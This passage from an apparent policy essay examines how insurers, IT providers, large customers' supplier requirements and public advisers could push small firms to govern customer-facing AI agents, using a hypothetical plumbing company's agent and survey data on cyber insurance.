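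Low premiums probably explain much of this. If AI cover added $100 a year to the plumbing company's policy, the insurer would need five years of those added premiums to recover the cost of a $500 expert inspection of the agent. AIUC's approach avoids this problem when the vendor buys the audit, because one audit of a scheduling company's AI receptionist could cover thousands of small firms. It wouldn't cover the refund connection that the plumbing company's IT firm added, though.

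AIUC says its prices will reflect how safe a system is. That gives a firm a reason to make its agent safer, as long as the insurer can tell safer agents from riskier ones. In *AI liability emerges as “the new cyber” for SMEs*, HSB's Timothy Zeilman says that insurers can start to model how severe AI losses might be, but that their frequency remains highly uncertain. Without knowing how often losses will happen, an insurer can't work out how much a daily refund cap should reduce the premium.

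Demand for generative AI cover may be strong among larger companies. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry body, surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance. More than 90% saw a need for such cover, and two thirds said they were willing to pay more for it. However, their answers did not commit them to buying anything, and people who work with insurance may be more likely than others to see a need for it.

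### Whether cyber insurance made small firms safer

Cyber insurance has had longer to change behaviour, but the British evidence that it did so in small firms is mostly anecdotal. A charity told DSIT's interviewers that insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without Cyber Essentials. Another had never found the scheme very useful but was considering the Plus certificate because insurers increasingly asked for it. Insurers can evidently push some organisations towards a standard, even when those organisations don't value it for its own sake.

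Pressure from insurers may be weaker at many small firms. In DSIT's survey, 55% of businesses with 10 to 49 employees had some cyber insurance, but 15% had a separate cyber policy and 40% were covered under a wider policy, where the insurer probably asks less about security. Over two years, the share of all businesses with cyber insurance rose from 43% to 47%, but risk assessments became no more common among firms with 10 to 49 employees.

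These trends can't show whether insurers make firms safer. Insured firms may be safer because insurers made them improve, or because insurers turned down the careless ones. DSIT doesn't compare insured firms with similar uninsured firms, which would be a first step towards separating these explanations. Some buyers also value the insurer's advice more than the financial cover. One person handling security alone at a medium-sized company said that access to professional guidance was a main reason for buying the policy.

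Insurers don't oversee firms that never apply for coverage. Among British businesses without cyber insurance, 39% said one reason was that they didn't know about it. Insurers also have little interest in small losses. If the plumbing company had a policy that covered fraudulent payments with a $2,500 deductible, the $1,900 in refunds would cost the insurer nothing. General liability insurance wouldn't cover the refunds either, because it pays for harm to other people and the company had lost its own money.

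### What large customers can demand

A large customer can give firms a reason to follow a framework by refusing to buy from those that don't. Suppose a bank hires a 30-person company to answer calls from borrowers, and that company uses an AI agent. If the bank follows ISO/IEC 42001, it has to consider how it deals with AI suppliers. It might use a questionnaire to ask the company whether it is certified to that standard or follows the NIST framework, who oversees the agent and how quickly someone can stop it.

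The bank can then write the answers into the contract. The call company might have to tell the bank before using AI on borrowers' data, keep records of what the agent did, report incidents within a day and allow an audit. It might also have to impose the same terms on its own suppliers, which extends the requirements to firms that have never dealt with the bank. A small software company three contracts down could promise to follow a framework that its owner learned of only through the contract.

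DSIT found that 41% of large British businesses required suppliers to hold some cybersecurity certificate or accreditation in late 2025, up from 21% a year earlier. The sample included only 155 large businesses, but the rise was statistically significant. Across businesses of all sizes, 11% had such a requirement. DSIT has no equivalent figure for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard. So few organisations hold that certificate that a buyer who insisted on it would have few suppliers to choose from.

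One small information and communications firm told DSIT that it was looking into Cyber Essentials "purely because clients are asking for it". A large real estate business had begun requiring Cyber Essentials Plus from all new suppliers. It chose the Plus version because auditors test the systems, so the result is "not just self-reported", an assurance that an unchecked questionnaire about AI wouldn't give.

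Customers can enforce insurance requirements in the same way. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that businesses routinely refuse suppliers who can't prove they have the relevant cover. The usual certificate of insurance lists policies and their limits, so a supplier could currently satisfy a customer without either of them noticing that the policy excludes AI. If the customer started asking for proof of AI cover, a small supplier would have to check its policy's exclusions.

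The customer mostly sees documents, and it cares only about risks to itself. The bank cares whether the call company's agent leaks borrowers' data, but it has little reason to care whether the same agent overpays the call company's other customers.

### Why households don't send questionnaires

A plumbing company that works only for households faces none of this. A homeowner with a leaking tap wants it fixed quickly and won't ask who reviews the AI's refunds. Checking also takes a homeowner far more time relative to the size of the job. If a property manager spends two hours vetting a plumber for 400 flats, that is 18 seconds per flat, while a homeowner would spend the same two hours on a single visit.

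Households can leave bad reviews, dispute charges and go elsewhere next time, but only over mistakes they notice.

Demands from large customers do not reach many small firms with customer-facing agents, including hairdressers, restaurants and most tradespeople. The most exposed firms sell software, staffing, payroll or call handling to banks, hospitals and other large organisations. These firms are more likely to have someone who can answer a questionnaire, so the pressure tends to fall on small firms that were already better prepared.

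### Public business advisers

Public advisers could help firms that have no MSP and no large customers. In the United States, federally supported Small Business Development Centers offer advice and training. In Goldman Sachs' survey of small-business owners, 73% said they would benefit from more training and resources on AI, and 85% supported the AI for Main Street Act, which directs the centers and the Small Business Administration to provide such help.

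Those figures measure what owners would welcome, not how many firms the centers have advised on AI or whether any of those firms changed how they ran an agent. British evidence suggests that businesses turn to public bodies for advice much less often than to private ones. When DSIT asked businesses where they had looked for security advice, only 4% named any government or public source.

### The plumbing company's outside help

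Suppose the plumbing company mostly serves households but also looks after 400 flats for a property manager. The table follows four failures through the three outside parties.

| What goes wrong | IT firm | Insurer | Property manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty fraudulent $95 refunds | Could have added a cap, and can cut the connection | Learns of it only if the company claims | Unlikely to hear of it |
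| An undeserved $80 refund to a real customer | Doesn't know what the plumber found | Never hears of it | Hears only if the refund was for one of its flats |
| Bad advice from the agent floods a flat | Could have stopped the agent from giving repair advice | Pays or refuses, depending on the exclusions | Hears from the tenant and can end the contract |
| The agent tells a stranger when a tenant expects a plumber | Could have turned off caller recognition | May pay under a cyber policy | Can demand changes, if it finds out |

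Only the IT firm could prevent all the failures except the undeserved refund, and it could do so with existing technology. But nobody has asked it to, and its current contract may not pay for the work. The property manager could change that by adding a line to its next contract that requires the plumbing company to have someone other than the agent's builder check what the agent can access. The plumbing company's owner would have a reason to pay for the check, and the households would benefit too. If the property manager moved its 400 flats to another plumber, the same requirement would apply there.
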